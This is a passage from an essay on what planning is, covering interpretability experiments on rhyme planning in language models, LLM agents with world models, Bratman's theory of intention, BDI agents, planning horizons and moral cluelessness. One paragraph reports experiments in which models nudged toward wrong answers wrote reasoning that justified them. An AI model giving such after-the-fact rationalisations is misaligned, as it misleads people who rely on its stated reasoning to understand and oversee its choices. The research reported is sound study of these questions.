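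Only Gemma-3-27B, a Google model with 27 billion parameters, responded clearly at the line break. It switched to the new rhyme 63 per cent of the time when the researchers replaced the activations there in its most responsive layer. The other models hardly responded at the line break, though most switched readily when the researchers made the same replacement at the rhyme word. Just five of Gemma-3-27B's attention heads, the parts of a model that fetch information from earlier tokens, could account for about 90 per cent of the effect at the line break.

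These results fit those of Maar and colleagues better than the headline claims suggest. Maar and colleagues could steer all their models at the rhyme word, but found a pronounced effect at the line break only in Gemma-3-27B and Gemma-2-9B. Ma and Rui didn't test Gemma-2-9B.

### Planning or improvising?

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) set the most demanding criteria in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. A feature must point to a specific later word. Suppressing the feature must change the next token and at least one more token before the planned word, and must remove the planned word from the text. If a feature matters only immediately before the word appears, they call this improvisation.

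Gemma-2-2B completed the carrot line with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". The rhyme was good, but none of the model's features met the criteria. Features for the right sounds and for compulsion ("had to grab") combined at the last moment to produce "habit".

The same model sometimes planned when writing computer code. In one task it had to sort a list of pairs by their second item, which the programming language numbers as 1 because it counts from zero. The model already represented this "1" when it wrote a comma several tokens earlier. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model closed the bracket instead and never wrote the instruction to use the second item. Elsewhere in the code it improvised, sometimes switching between planning and improvising from one token to the next.

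Nainani and colleagues also leave some cases undecided. If the future word already appears in the prompt, the feature may only be tracking that earlier use. If suppressing a feature turns the output into nonsense, the future word will disappear whether or not the model planned it.

### How much of the disagreement is about definitions?

| Criteria | What the model must represent in advance | What it must influence | Result |
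|---|---|---|---|
| Nainani and colleagues | a specific word | that word, the next token and at least one in between | Gemma-2-2B improvises its couplet but sometimes plans in code |
| Hanna and Ameisen | a word or concept | the later word and the words that prepare for it | reliable for "an" at 14 billion parameters, but no strong backward planning in couplets |
| Maar and colleagues | any property of a later word, such as its rhyme | the later word and the words that make it likelier | signs of planning in all 23 models |
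| Ma and Rui | the rhyme, at the line break | the final rhyme | clear only in Gemma-3-27B |

Suppose a model keeps the sound "-ight" active while it writes the second line, so that the sound slightly influences its wording, but selects "night" only at the end. This model plans by Maar and colleagues' criteria but improvises by Nainani and colleagues', because it didn't select a specific word in advance. If it gets the sound by attending back to "fright", it also lacks a planning site at the line break. The same model could fit all of these descriptions, so claims that planning is "universal" and claims that it is "rare" partly describe the same facts in different terms.

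Different definitions don't explain all the differences in results. Gemma-3-27B uses its line break in a way that a Llama model more than twice its size doesn't, so size alone can't be responsible either. Hanna and Ameisen define backward planning in much the same way as Maar and colleagues, but they disagree about whether the words inside a Qwen couplet prepare for the rhyme. This may be partly because they tested it differently. Maar and colleagues compared the models with chance, so even slight preparation counted. Hanna and Ameisen compared original and steered lines while still steering the model towards the new rhyme, which may have left little for the earlier words to contribute. Running both tests on the same couplets would help settle this.

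Whether a model plans may also depend on the task. Hanna and Ameisen found different mechanisms for articles and for couplets, and Maar and colleagues found different ones for rhymes and for answers to questions. A model may learn to look ahead where this often improves its predictions and never learn to do so elsewhere. The largest open model in these experiments had 70 billion parameters, so the results are a poor guide to what the strongest models of 2026 can do.

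### Does a model that plans a rhyme compare alternatives?

None of these criteria requires a model to evaluate more than one option. A model that always represented "rabbit" first and wrote the rest of the line to fit could satisfy both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions without choosing between alternatives.

Claude 3.5 Haiku did have two candidates for the end of the couplet, since "rabbit" and "habit" were active together and suppressing one led the model to use the other. They resemble the two routes in Sokoban, where the researchers traced how each route grew towards the target and found the connections that let one suppress the other. But there is no comparable evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted how a line ending in each word would turn out. The model may have chosen "rabbit" because it goes well with "carrot".

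Working towards a word chosen in advance is more like regression planning, so the couplet experiments support a broader definition of planning than simulate-and-select.

To show selection, an experimenter would have to change what the model predicts about one candidate without changing the candidate. For example, if the experimenter made the model predict that a line ending in "rabbit" would be clumsy, a model that selects should switch to "habit". None of the couplet experiments made this kind of change.

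### Planning in written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text can include an explicit comparison of options. A model controlling the vault robot might write that the key is likely to work but slow, that the window is quicker but riskier, and that it will therefore use the key. This text contains a prediction for each option and a choice between them. If the model wrote only "take the key, open the door, go in", the text would contain a plan but not show how the model arrived at it.

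*Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) makes a similar distinction. In what it calls simulative reasoning, an agent must use a world model to simulate and select. Ordinary written reasoning does not require this, and its developers rely on planning to emerge from training. The paper also states a theoretical result that adding a reasonably accurate world model to any existing policy can produce a combined policy that is at least as good, and better whenever simulation finds an improvement.

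That benefit depends on the agent using the predictions well. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) examines when agents with access to a simulator consult it and how they interpret the futures it predicts. As the title indicates, they fail to use it for foresight. Access to a simulator is therefore not enough to make an agent plan with it.

Training can teach a model to reason in this way. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of language-model agents, describes a system called Dyna-Mind that learns in two stages. The model first learns to imitate written examples, built from search trees from a real environment, in which the reasoning simulates several options, compares them and chooses one. It then carries out its imagined plans in the environment and receives a written account of what happened, which trains it to predict better and succeed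 more often.

Dyna-Mind reports that better simulation correlated with more success at the task. This is encouraging, but the training improves both at once, so the correlation doesn't show that the model chooses *because of* its predictions. The survey also describes agents that learn to predict during training and then act without writing any predictions down. This saves time, but like Dreamer, these agents don't simulate futures when choosing an action.

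Even when a model writes a careful comparison of options, it may have already chosen one. Maar and colleagues point to experiments in which researchers nudged models towards wrong answers and the models often wrote reasoning that justified those answers. They interpret this as implicit planning, with the answer as the goal and the reasoning as the words that lead up to it. If they are right, a latent plan produced the written reasoning, and the model was not choosing among the options as it wrote about them.

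Anyone can edit a written prediction, which is an advantage over activations. An experimenter could change "the key will probably work" to "the key will probably snap", leave the earlier reasoning unchanged, and let the model continue. If the model now chooses the window, the prediction affected its choice. If it still takes the key across many such cases, its written comparison of the options probably didn't affect the choice.

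## Is a plan more than the best imagined course of action?

Suppose the vault robot runs its 27 simulations, picks "take, open, enter", and then loses all record of the result. It has met every condition of the simulate-and-select definition but has nothing to guide its next three steps. If it runs the simulations again before each action, it will still reach the vault, so perhaps it needs nothing more. The philosopher Michael Bratman thinks that people do need something more. In his view, someone with a plan is committed to a course of action, and that commitment affects what she does and thinks about until she has carried out the plan.

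### Bratman's account of plans

Bratman (1987) developed this view in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, which treats intentions as parts of larger plans that are still incomplete. *Planning and the Stability of Intention* gives the example of Bratman's own intention to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. He hasn't decided how to get to the airport, so his plan is partial and leaves him a problem to solve. He also plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, which rules out the afternoon limousine before he has considered its price or comfort. That leaves a cab or a bus, and he chooses between them by weighing speed and convenience against cost. If he settles on a cab at six, at six he will normally try to take one without reconsidering whether to fly.

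*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) describes two kinds of gaps in plans. A plan may cover some hours and leave others open, or it may settle an end and leave the means open. For example, someone may decide to buy a book without deciding which way to walk to the shop or which credit card to use. Leaving the means open also avoids needless conflicts between plans. A plan to spend all one's cash at lunch conflicts with a plan to pay cash for a book, but not with a plan to buy the book that leaves the payment method open. The strict formula for simulate-and-select doesn't allow such gaps, because it returns an action for every step up to the horizon.

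Bratman gives two reasons why people settle things in advance rather than deciding as they go. Thinking takes time, and there may not be enough of it when the moment to act arrives. People also need to coordinate, both with others and with themselves at other times. For example, his wife can arrange to meet his flight only if she can count on his being on it, and he has to fit the rest of his weekend around the flight.

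### When simulation ends in a tie

The value of commitment is clearest when simulation rates the options equally. Suppose a robot stands in the middle of a corridor, ten steps from a door at each end, and both doors lead to the vault. Simulation gives the doors the same score, so the robot picks one at random. If it forgets its choice after one step and compares the doors again, an accurate model will break the tie, because one door is now nine steps away and the other eleven. But if its predictions are too rough to tell the doors apart wherever it stands, it will keep stepping left or right at random and take 100 steps on average to reach a door, compared with ten if it keeps to its first choice.

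Better predictions don't help when two people have to make the same choice between equally good options. For example, two friends want to meet at one of two cafés but can't contact each other that day. They'll meet half the time if each picks at random, but every time if they settled on a café the day before and both stick to it.

A defender of the simulate-and-select definition can reply that simulation now does decide, because each friend predicts that the other will be at the agreed café. That is true, but the prediction is reliable only because both of them treat the agreement as settled. The same applies to one person at different times. Buying a ticket today for tomorrow's train makes sense only if the buyer can count on catching the train. Even the robot's first step depends on its later ones, since taking the key is pointless unless it goes on to open the door. A planner therefore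 has to predict its own future actions as well as the world, and commitment is one way to make them predictable. (If one route is clearly best, a robot that replans can also predict that it will reach the same answer next time.)

### The challenge from reinforcement learning

*Plans, Planning, and Intention*, the conference abstract that defines planning as simulation with a model, argues that Bratman has the order of events wrong. According to the abstract, he claims that forming an intention ends deliberation, comes before planning, and prompts a switch from thinking about ends to thinking about means.

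The abstract disputes the claim about deliberation, arguing that agents deliberate by simulating outcomes. If so, planning and deliberation are the same process, and an intention can at best form during it. The abstract also disputes the claim about means and ends, arguing that an agent works out what an end is worth by simulating the actions that lead to it. Those actions are the means, so the agent selects means and ends together. The abstract's evidence comes from experiments like the two-step task.

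The argument about deliberation relies on using "planning" for all deliberation by simulation. For Bratman, the planning that follows an intention is working out how to carry it out. A traveller could simulate her options on Thursday and decide to fly, then simulate again on Sunday to choose between the cab and the bus. Both would be planning if planning is simulation with a model, but her intention to fly would still end Thursday's deliberation and come before Sunday's. To refute Bratman, a critic would have to show that the question of whether to fly stayed open between Thursday and Sunday. The two-step task can't show this, because participants make both choices within moments and have little reason to settle anything in advance.

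The argument about means and ends is stronger. Whether it was worth entering the vault depended on the cost of the key and the window, and a traveller may give up a trip when she sees the fares. Nobody can sensibly choose an end without knowing anything about the means. But a rough idea of the means may be enough, so a planner can assess the end and the means together and still select them at different times. The traveller can decide to fly because she expects to find some reasonably cheap way of getting to the airport, and choose how to get there later.

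### Options

Reinforcement learning has its own way of choosing the large step before the small ones. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, introduced *options*, each of which bundles a course of action into a single choice. An option has three parts,

$$o = \langle \mathcal{I}, \pi, \beta \rangle.$$

The set $\mathcal{I}$ contains the states in which the agent can start the option, the policy $\pi$ determines the agent's actions while the option runs, and $\beta$ gives the probability of stopping in each state. An option for opening a door might be available wherever there is a door. Following its policy, the agent would reach for the handle, grasp it and turn it, and the option would end once the door was open.

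Options greatly reduce the computation needed for planning. With three actions to choose from at each step, there are 531,441 sequences of twelve steps. If the robot instead chooses among three options that each take four steps, it can cover the same twelve steps with 27 sequences.

*Plans, Planning, and Intention* uses options to argue against Bratman. Its example is an agent that chooses to get a drink and chooses the arm movements for picking it up. The agent can bundle the movements into an option and simulate that. But an agent that simulates "get a drink" as one step can choose it without considering any arm movements. The paper that *Plans, Planning, and Intention* cites on options, by Sutton and colleagues, begins with a traveller who follows the order Bratman describes. The traveller weighs the benefits of a trip against its expense, decides to go, and only then chooses whether to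 fly or drive.

Options also give an agent a simple form of commitment. Under an ordinary policy, a robot's action depends only on its present state. With options, it also depends on which option the robot chose earlier and is still carrying out. Two robots in the same spot may therefore walk in different directions, because one is fetching the key and the other is on its way to ring the owner.

But an option is less flexible than Bratman's partial plans. Its policy already specifies what to do in every state where it might be running, so it leaves the agent no details to fill in later. It also doesn't filter other choices the way meeting a friend rules out the limousine. Sutton and colleagues show that an agent can do better than it planned by interrupting an option partway through. But they don't account for the effort of the thinking this requires, and for Bratman that effort is one of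 the main reasons to keep a plan.

### When should a planner reopen a plan?

The philosopher Donald Davidson compared an intention about the future to an "interim report" on what seems best given what one knows now. If that view turns out to be wrong, he saw no general reason to act on the intention. This fits the simulate-and-select definition, since a plan that is only the highest-scoring option should change whenever another option scores higher.

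Bratman replies with the example of someone who has decided to see a play and learns on the way that she could hear a string quartet instead. Suppose she would gain 5 more units of value from the quartet than from the play, but would lose 8 by rethinking the evening and rearranging her other plans. If she reconsidered, she would choose the quartet and end up worse off than if she had not reconsidered. Bratman concludes that it can be reasonable to carry out an intention that one would reasonably drop on reflection.

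She can't compare the 5 with the 8 without doing much of the thinking she wants to avoid. People mostly rely on habits to decide when to reconsider. Bratman judges those habits by how well they serve a person in the long run, so a good habit will sometimes lead her to miss a better concert.

People also imagine other possibilities without meaning to. Junker (2025), in *How We Think*, cites estimates that people spend 30 to 50 per cent of their waking hours mind-wandering, often about the future and their goals. This can help them think of better things to do, but too much of it could unsettle the intentions that long projects depend on. Junker thinks mind-wandering can be reconciled with stable intentions, so a plan can be stable even if its owner sometimes questions it.

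### Agents with beliefs, desires and intentions

The 1988 paper by Bratman and colleagues turned this account into a design for a machine. A *belief-desire-intention agent* stores its intentions separately from its beliefs about the world and its desires. In their design, one component proposes ways to fill gaps in the agent's plans, and another looks for new opportunities. A filter discards proposals that conflict with existing plans, and the agent weighs the rest. If a conflicting proposal looks important enough, an override can let it through, and the agent then compares it with what it had intended to do before deciding whether to accept it.

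Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, stresses that the override must take much less computation than the full comparison, or the agent might as well deliberate from scratch every time. It will therefore make mistakes. Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette tested a simple version in Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent earns points by pushing tiles into holes while new holes keep appearing. Their agent reconsidered only if

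$$\text{points for new hole} - \text{points for current hole} > v.$$

With $v = 10$, an agent heading for a 20-point hole ignores a new one worth 25 but stops to consider one worth 40. It ignores the 25-point hole even if that hole is right beside its path and would take almost no time to fill. Cariani suggests a more general rule: the agent should reconsider when an alternative is good enough in *any* respect that it can check with almost no effort. In Tileworld, the agent might check the distance to the hole as well as its points.

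How often an agent should reconsider its plan depends on how fast the world changes. In other Tileworld simulations that Cariani describes, agents that never reconsidered before finishing a task did better when the world changed slowly, while agents that reconsidered at every clock tick did best when it changed very fast.

Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, distinguish agents by what will make them give up an intention. Suppose the vault robot intends to use the key. A *blindly committed* robot refuses to accept any new belief or desire that conflicts with this intention, so it keeps fetching the key even after the owner changes the lock. A *single-minded* robot gives up once it believes that the key no longer works. An *open-minded* robot also gives up if it no longer wants to enter the vault. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, had similarly defined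 commitment by when an agent may drop a goal. Rao and Georgeff also describe a practical use of this research, an air-traffic system then on trial at Sydney airport that worked out landing sequences while the wind and the aircraft's positions kept changing.

### Replanning at every step

If thinking took no time or effort and predictions were accurate, an agent on its own could replan before every action without losing anything, because keeping the old plan would always be one of its options. Cariani accepts that an agent with effectively unlimited computing power for its task does not need a filter. Bratman's argument from the time and effort of thinking therefore applies only to limited planners. His argument from coordination also applies to planners without those limits, because the two friends must still agree on a café however fast they think.

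Language models are limited planners, and replanning can make them worse. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, propose that an agent should make a new plan only if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V(p_{\text{new}}) - V(p_{\text{old}})\big] > C_{\text{tokens}} + C_{\text{latency}} + C_{\text{noise}}.$$

The left side is how much better they expect the agent to do with a new plan $p_{\text{new}}$ than with the old one $p_{\text{old}}$. The right side adds up the costs of writing the plan, of the delay, and of the instability that comes from switching plans. They model the cost of instability as rising with how often the agent replans and how bad the plans are, so it would be zero if every plan were perfect.

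In one study, Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from 2024, played a Minecraft-like survival game and searched for a path through a network it could see only in part. In both tasks, it did best when it planned every few steps, and worse when it planned before every action or never planned. In the network, it backtracked most when it planned before every action. Prompting the model to plan only when necessary didn't work reliably, but training did. In the survival game, a model with 8 billion parameters that had this training slightly outscored the 70-billion-parameter model without it, and wrote 85 per cent less text.

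Agents can also differ in how far ahead they plan when their information is incomplete. In *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) had language models look for a coin in a nine-room building without telling them how the rooms were connected. "Conservative" agents planned only as far as what they had seen allowed. "Aggressive" agents guessed the rest, planned all the way to the coin, and replanned only when an action failed. Both succeeded about equally often. Without hints about the layout, the aggressive agents made only slightly fewer calls to the model and attempted far more impossible moves. With accurate statistics, such as that one room was east of another 86 per cent of the time, they made about 40 per cent fewer calls than the conservative agents but still had more failed actions.

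Huang and colleagues therefore recommend long plans when the agent has reliable background knowledge and mistakes do little harm, as on a familiar website, and short ones when mistakes do serious harm, as in a laboratory. They also found that the models treated probable connections almost as facts. Treating them this way is a different kind of commitment from the one Bratman describes, because an agent could plan a whole route on guesses and still be ready to drop it as soon as something went wrong.

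### Plans as resources for improvising

Agre and Chapman (1988), in *What are plans for?*, treated a plan as one resource among others for deciding what to do. They thought plans were more like directions from another person, which the user has to interpret and fit to the situation, than like computer programs, which a clever planner writes and a simple mechanism executes. They blamed the program view for a practice already common in the 1980s, replanning only after an action fails. They compared this to waiting for a car to hit something before changing direction. Suppose someone is about to go through the kitchen door to fetch a pen. The door may be closed, or there may be a pen on a desk just outside it. Someone following a program that mentions neither possibility will be stopped by the door or walk past the pen, and nobody could list everything that might matter.

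Lucy Suchman had made a similar criticism in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), which begins by contrasting two ways of navigating the open sea. European navigators chart a course and relate every move to it, while navigators from Truk, in Micronesia, set off with an objective and steer by the wind, waves and stars as they find them. Suchman argued that all action depends on circumstances in this way, even when people have a plan.

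Agre and Chapman built Pengi, a program that improvises as it plays a video game in which a penguin kills bees by kicking ice cubes at them. Sometimes no cube is in line with a bee, and the penguin first has to kick one cube against another so that it stops in the right place. A conventional planner might write out four steps for this, but Pengi makes no plans and reasons afresh at every moment. According to Agre and Chapman, it still uses ideas about what might happen next. Chapman later wrote that plans are neither necessary nor necessarily useful in activity.

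That is plausible for a fast game with one player, but less so for a flight that someone else is meeting. The criticism also applies mainly to accounts that treat a plan as a complete sequence of actions to be executed mechanically. Bratman's partial plans leave much more room for improvising, because a traveller can treat her flight as settled and still decide from moment to moment how to get through the traffic.

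### Does carrying out a plan count as planning?

There are good reasons to distinguish planning from carrying out a plan, though some writers in agent foundations count both as planning. One person can carry out another's plan. When people wrote plans for the agent that Paglieri and colleagues had trained, it completed the survival game by collecting diamonds, which it had never done with its own plans. Planning and execution can also fail separately. For example, an agent might plan a purchase correctly and then click the wrong button. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) therefore assesses the two separately.

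When a plan is partial, planning and carrying out the plan may overlap in time. The traveller is already carrying out her plan to fly home when she packs her bag, and she is still planning when she chooses the cab. The two activities are still distinct, because riding in the cab isn't planning.

Planning doesn't require commitment either. Bratman and colleagues distinguish plans that an agent has adopted from plans that it merely knows, like recipes. Someone who works out a bicycle route for Saturday in case it is dry, and a museum visit in case it rains, has planned both even if she doesn't yet intend to do either. Bratman's account is therefore best understood as describing what it is to *have* a plan and act on it, and the simulate-and-select definition as describing one way to work out a plan. The forgetful robot did plan, just as a traveller may plan a route and then forget it.

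The simulate-and-select definition also covers decisions that don't lead to a plan. A driver who sees a ball roll into the road may picture a child running after it and brake. She has predicted the results of braking and of driving on, and used those predictions to choose, but she hasn't decided anything beyond pressing the pedal. Agre and Chapman complained that people were beginning to use "planning" for any sensible action, and insisted that the word should at least imply a plan. By that standard, the definition describes a way of deciding, which counts as planning only if it works out something to do later.

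*Rational decision-making in resource-bounded agents* argues that an agent should choose its actions by choosing plans that include them. It adds that plans can't simply be ranked by expected value. For example, a plan to fly home and buy milk may be worth more than a plan to fly home, but an agent doesn't have to choose between them.

PlaNet is a borderline case. Before each action, it works out a whole sequence of actions, and after acting it may discard most of that sequence and start again. AI researchers call this planning, with some justification, because PlaNet does work out what it could do later. But it is committed only to the next action, so it never has a plan in Bratman's sense.

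## Is wisdom good planning over a long horizon?

Decisions that people call wise, such as training for a profession or saving for old age, often reach much further ahead than PlaNet's short plans. This suggests that wisdom may just be good planning over a long horizon.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, suggested something similar in 2009. He thought that if intelligence is the ability to achieve complex goals, wisdom is partly about which goals to focus on. In his view, wise goals are longer-term, and broader because they include other minds. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, defined wisdom differently, as roughly "thinking/planning which is good at avoiding large-scale errors".

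These definitions overlap, but a large error can take effect within seconds, as when someone drives onto a flooded road. Cotton-Barratt also describes a plan that is smart but not wise, in which each clever step follows well from the last but the plan as a whole works against the original goal. For example, a father might take a demanding job to give his children a better life, move abroad for a promotion, and end up hardly seeing them. He looked years ahead at every step but stopped checking whether the steps served what he wanted.

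### Changing only the horizon

To see what a longer horizon does by itself, suppose a worker has two job offers. Job A pays 2 a year, in tens of thousands of pounds. Job B pays nothing for three years of training and 5 a year after that. Over $H$ years, where $H$ is at least 3, the totals are

$$A(H) = 2H, \qquad B(H) = 5(H-3).$$

| Horizon | Job A | Job B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 6 | 0 |
| 4 years | 8 | 5 |
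| 5 years | 10 | 10 |
| 6 years | 12 | 15 |
| 10 years | 20 | 35 |

A is better below five years and B is better above. Discounting has a similar effect. If the payments never end, and each year counts for $\gamma$ times as much as the year before, the jobs are worth

$$A = \frac{2}{1-\gamma}, \qquad B = \frac{5\gamma^3}{1-\gamma}.$$

B is therefore better when $\gamma^3$ is more than 0.4, which happens when the discount factor is above about 0.74. At a discount factor of 0.7, A is worth 6.7 and B is worth 5.7. At 0.8, A is worth 10 and B is worth 12.8.

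In both cases the planner considers the same two jobs, predicts the same payments and picks the higher total. Only the evaluator differs, by counting more years or giving later years more weight. If choosing B is wise and choosing A is foolish, then changing one number in a spreadsheet is enough to make a planner wise.

B may not even be the wise choice. A worker who knows she will emigrate in four years would get 8 from A and 5 from B, so planning over a longer horizon gives the wrong answer by counting payments she will never receive. It can also give the wrong answer for a worker who can't pay next month's rent, because it ignores that she may not be able to afford three years without wages.

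A longer horizon can also reverse a choice twice. Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, describe a fork where going left gives a reward of 10 at once. Going right gives 0, then 50, then −50, so it is worth $50\gamma - 50\gamma^2$. At a discount factor of 0.5 that is 12.5, so right is better. At both 0.1 and 0.9 it is 4.5, so left is better. Someone watching couldn't tell the short-sighted planner from the far-sighted one, since both go left. The short-sighted planner does so because it hardly counts the gain, and the far-sighted one because it counts the loss almost in full.

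Beyond some point, greater patience doesn't change the best choice. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2024) cites a proof that every world with finitely many states and actions has a *Blackwell discount factor*, above which the best policy stays the same. For the two jobs, it is the 0.74 calculated earlier, so a worker with a discount factor of 0.8 and one with 0.99 both choose B.

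### How errors build up

So far, the worker has known exactly what each job will pay. Real forecasts are less reliable, and their errors compound. If each step of a forecast is right with probability 0.95, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 steps are right is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36.$$

If each step of a forecast independently has a 95 per cent chance of being right, a 20-step forecast has about a 36 per cent chance of being wholly correct, and a 50-step forecast about 8 per cent. Raising the accuracy of each step to 99 per cent raises the 20-step figure to about 82 per cent.

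This calculation overstates the difficulty in one way, because a planner rarely needs every detail to be right. The worker can be wrong about her future colleagues and still be right that B pays more. But it may understate the difficulty in another way, since one mistake often leads to the next. Lefebvre and Durand prove a bound of the same form for a planner that follows the policy that looks best in its inaccurate model. If the probabilities of where a single step leads differ by at most 5 percentage points from those under the truly best policy, the probabilities of where 20 steps lead can differ by up to $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64 percentage points.

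Uncertainty can also make a patient person choose as if she were impatient. Suppose each employer has a 30 per cent chance every year of closing and permanently ending its payments. The expected payments then shrink each year exactly as they would with a discount factor of 0.7, so the worker should take A, even if she cares as much about her income in thirty years as about her income today. She should take B only if the yearly risk is below about 26 per cent.

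### Caring about the future and looking into it

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) distinguish two meanings of "horizon" in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. The *evaluation horizon* determines which consequences count when judging a decision. The *planning horizon* is how far ahead the planner looks when making it. A gardener may want her garden to thrive for forty years and still plan only one season at a time.

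When the model is accurate, planning over a shorter horizon takes less computation but risks a worse decision. When the model is estimated from limited data, a shorter planning horizon can lead to a better decision, even if the decision is evaluated over a longer one. Jiang and colleagues explain this as avoiding *overfitting*, which means mistaking chance patterns in the data for real ones. A planner with a discount factor of 0 chooses the action with the largest immediate reward, so errors about where actions lead don't affect its choice. As the discount factor rises, the model's predictions can make more policies optimal. In a world with 10 states and 2 actions, the number of policies that could be optimal can grow from 1 to at least 256 of the 1,024 possible. With little data, the policy that looks best may do so only by chance.

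Jiang and colleagues tested this in 1,000 randomly generated worlds of that size. They judged every policy with a discount factor of 0.99, but the planner had to estimate its model from between 5 and 50 short runs of experience. Planning with a discount factor below 0.99 could give better results, and the best discount factor tended to rise with more data. Lefebvre and Durand find that a short horizon may be especially useful when the planner can't observe the full state of the world, as people usually can't.

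The best planning horizon may also vary by situation. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained programs to estimate how much their model's errors would add up around each state, and to look further ahead where the accumulated error was small. This made learning more efficient. Similarly, a person might plan her pension contributions decades ahead but her love life only a few weeks ahead.

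A planner that adds stored values to the end of a short simulation may also gain little from simulating further ahead. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested such a planner and found that looking five steps ahead worked much better than looking one step ahead, but looking nine ahead eventually worked no better than five.

Whether wisdom is good planning over a long horizon therefore depends on which horizon is meant. For the planning horizon, the claim is wrong in many cases, because someone who knows her forecasts are poor may do better by looking less far ahead. The claim is more plausible for the evaluation horizon, since ignoring one's old age or one's grandchildren seems foolish. But a longer evaluation horizon makes decisions depend on effects that nobody can foresee.

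### Are we clueless about distant effects?

Philosophers call this problem *cluelessness*. James Lenman raised it in 2000 as an objection to consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* set out his argument. Many actions affect which people will later exist, and those people's lives have enormous effects that nobody can trace, so the consequences we can foresee are a tiny part of the total. If rightness depends on all the consequences, we can hardly ever know whether an act was right. We couldn't even know that Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust. Since we do know that, Lenman concludes that consequentialism is false.

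In *Cluelessness*, Greaves shows how a trivial act can have such effects. Suppose she stops to help an old lady across the road. This changes the timing of the rest of both their journeys, and they slightly delay or speed up other people. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a difference of a few seconds will almost certainly mean a different child. Everything that child does, and everything that follows from it, depends partly on the decision to stop.

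One might hope that these effects fade like ripples on a pond. Greaves rejects this, because the number of people whose existence depends on the act is likely to grow with each generation. One might also hope that the good and bad effects cancel out. To test that idea, treat each effect as worth either +1 or −1, with equal probability. After $n$ independent effects, the average distance of the total from zero is approximately

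$$\sqrt{\frac{2n}{\pi}},$$

which is about 8 for 100 effects and 80 for 10,000. The total becomes small relative to the number of effects, but it still grows, and it will probably be much larger than the value of helping someone across a road.

Greaves thinks expected value solves the problem in simple cases like this one. Helping the old lady might lead to the birth of a dictator in the 22nd century, but it is equally plausible that walking past her would. These possibilities change the expected value of both acts by the same amount, so the planner can ignore them and help.

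This reply depends on some version of the *principle of indifference*, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. Applied without restriction, the principle gives contradictory probabilities. If someone is about to take an unknown book from a shelf, dividing the possibilities into "red" and "not red" gives red a probability of one half, while dividing them into ten colours gives it one tenth. Lenman rejects the principle. Greaves replies that some restricted version must be right, since we rely on it for coins and in interpreting medical trials, although nobody knows exactly how to state the restriction.

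### When the reasons don't balance

Greaves finds other cases much harder. Insecticide-treated bednets prevent children from dying of malaria. They also affect population size, both because those children may have children of their own and because parents may have fewer children when more survive. There are serious arguments that a larger population would be good, and others that it would be bad. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so there is no reason to assume that they balance. Greaves calls this *complex cluelessness*.

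Suppose an action does 10 units of good now. Its distant effect will be worth +100 with probability $p$ and −100 otherwise. Its expected value is

$$10 + 100p - 100(1-p) = 200p - 90.$$

At $p = 0.5$ this is 10, at 0.6 it is 30, and at 0.4 it is −10. If the evidence shows only that $p$ is between 0.4 and 0.6, the planner doesn't know whether to act. More computing power won't help, because the planner has already done the calculation but lacks a justified value for $p$.

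Greaves considers representing such a state of mind by a set of probabilities instead of one. It is then unclear what to do when the probabilities favour different acts. One rule permits any act favoured by at least one of them, while a stricter rule permits only acts favoured by all of them, which may rule out every act. Greaves tentatively prefers to say that it is indeterminate which acts are permissible, because this best captures the discomfort people feel about such choices. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that her division of cases into simple and complex fails, and that cluelessness is worse than she thinks.

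Complex cluelessness is also common in private life. Greaves mentions choosing a degree or a job and deciding whether to have children, the decisions on which people most often want wise advice. She notes that most people make these decisions somewhat arbitrarily and aren't greatly troubled by it, and that someone who froze whenever the arguments were inconclusive would seem almost ill. If wisdom required working out all the distant consequences before deciding, nearly everyone we think of as wise would therefore fail to qualify.

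### Choosing without a reliable forecast

Several replies to cluelessness aim to make decisions less dependent on forecasts. *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014) argues that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even if we can't trace the effects of any one act. Thorstad and Mogensen (2020), in *Heuristics for clueless agents*, also defend rules of thumb, by distinguishing a rational way of deciding from a rational choice. But the evidence for such rules comes from effects people have observed. *Why expect "heuristics" to be robust to unknown unknowns?* asks why rules that work locally should also work over the very long run, which seems a fair question.

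Other researchers look for *robust* choices, which do reasonably well in many futures. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, advise deciding what outcome would be good enough, then seeking the option that achieves it in the widest range of circumstances. Engineers and policy analysts use such methods under *deep uncertainty*, when they can list possible futures but can't say how likely each one is.

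*General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* gives the example of the Thames Estuary 2100 project, which had to plan London's flood defences for a century. A wall too low would let the river flood the city, and one too high would waste billions of pounds. Climate models couldn't reliably predict local conditions so far ahead, so the project also drew on these newer methods. In one, *robust decision making*, analysts test a few policies against many simulated futures, use the failures to design better policies, and test again. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes a climate policy study that used 1,611 combinations of assumptions in this way.

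This is still planning by simulating futures and selecting a policy, but the planner chooses the policy that avoids doing badly rather than the one with the highest expected value.

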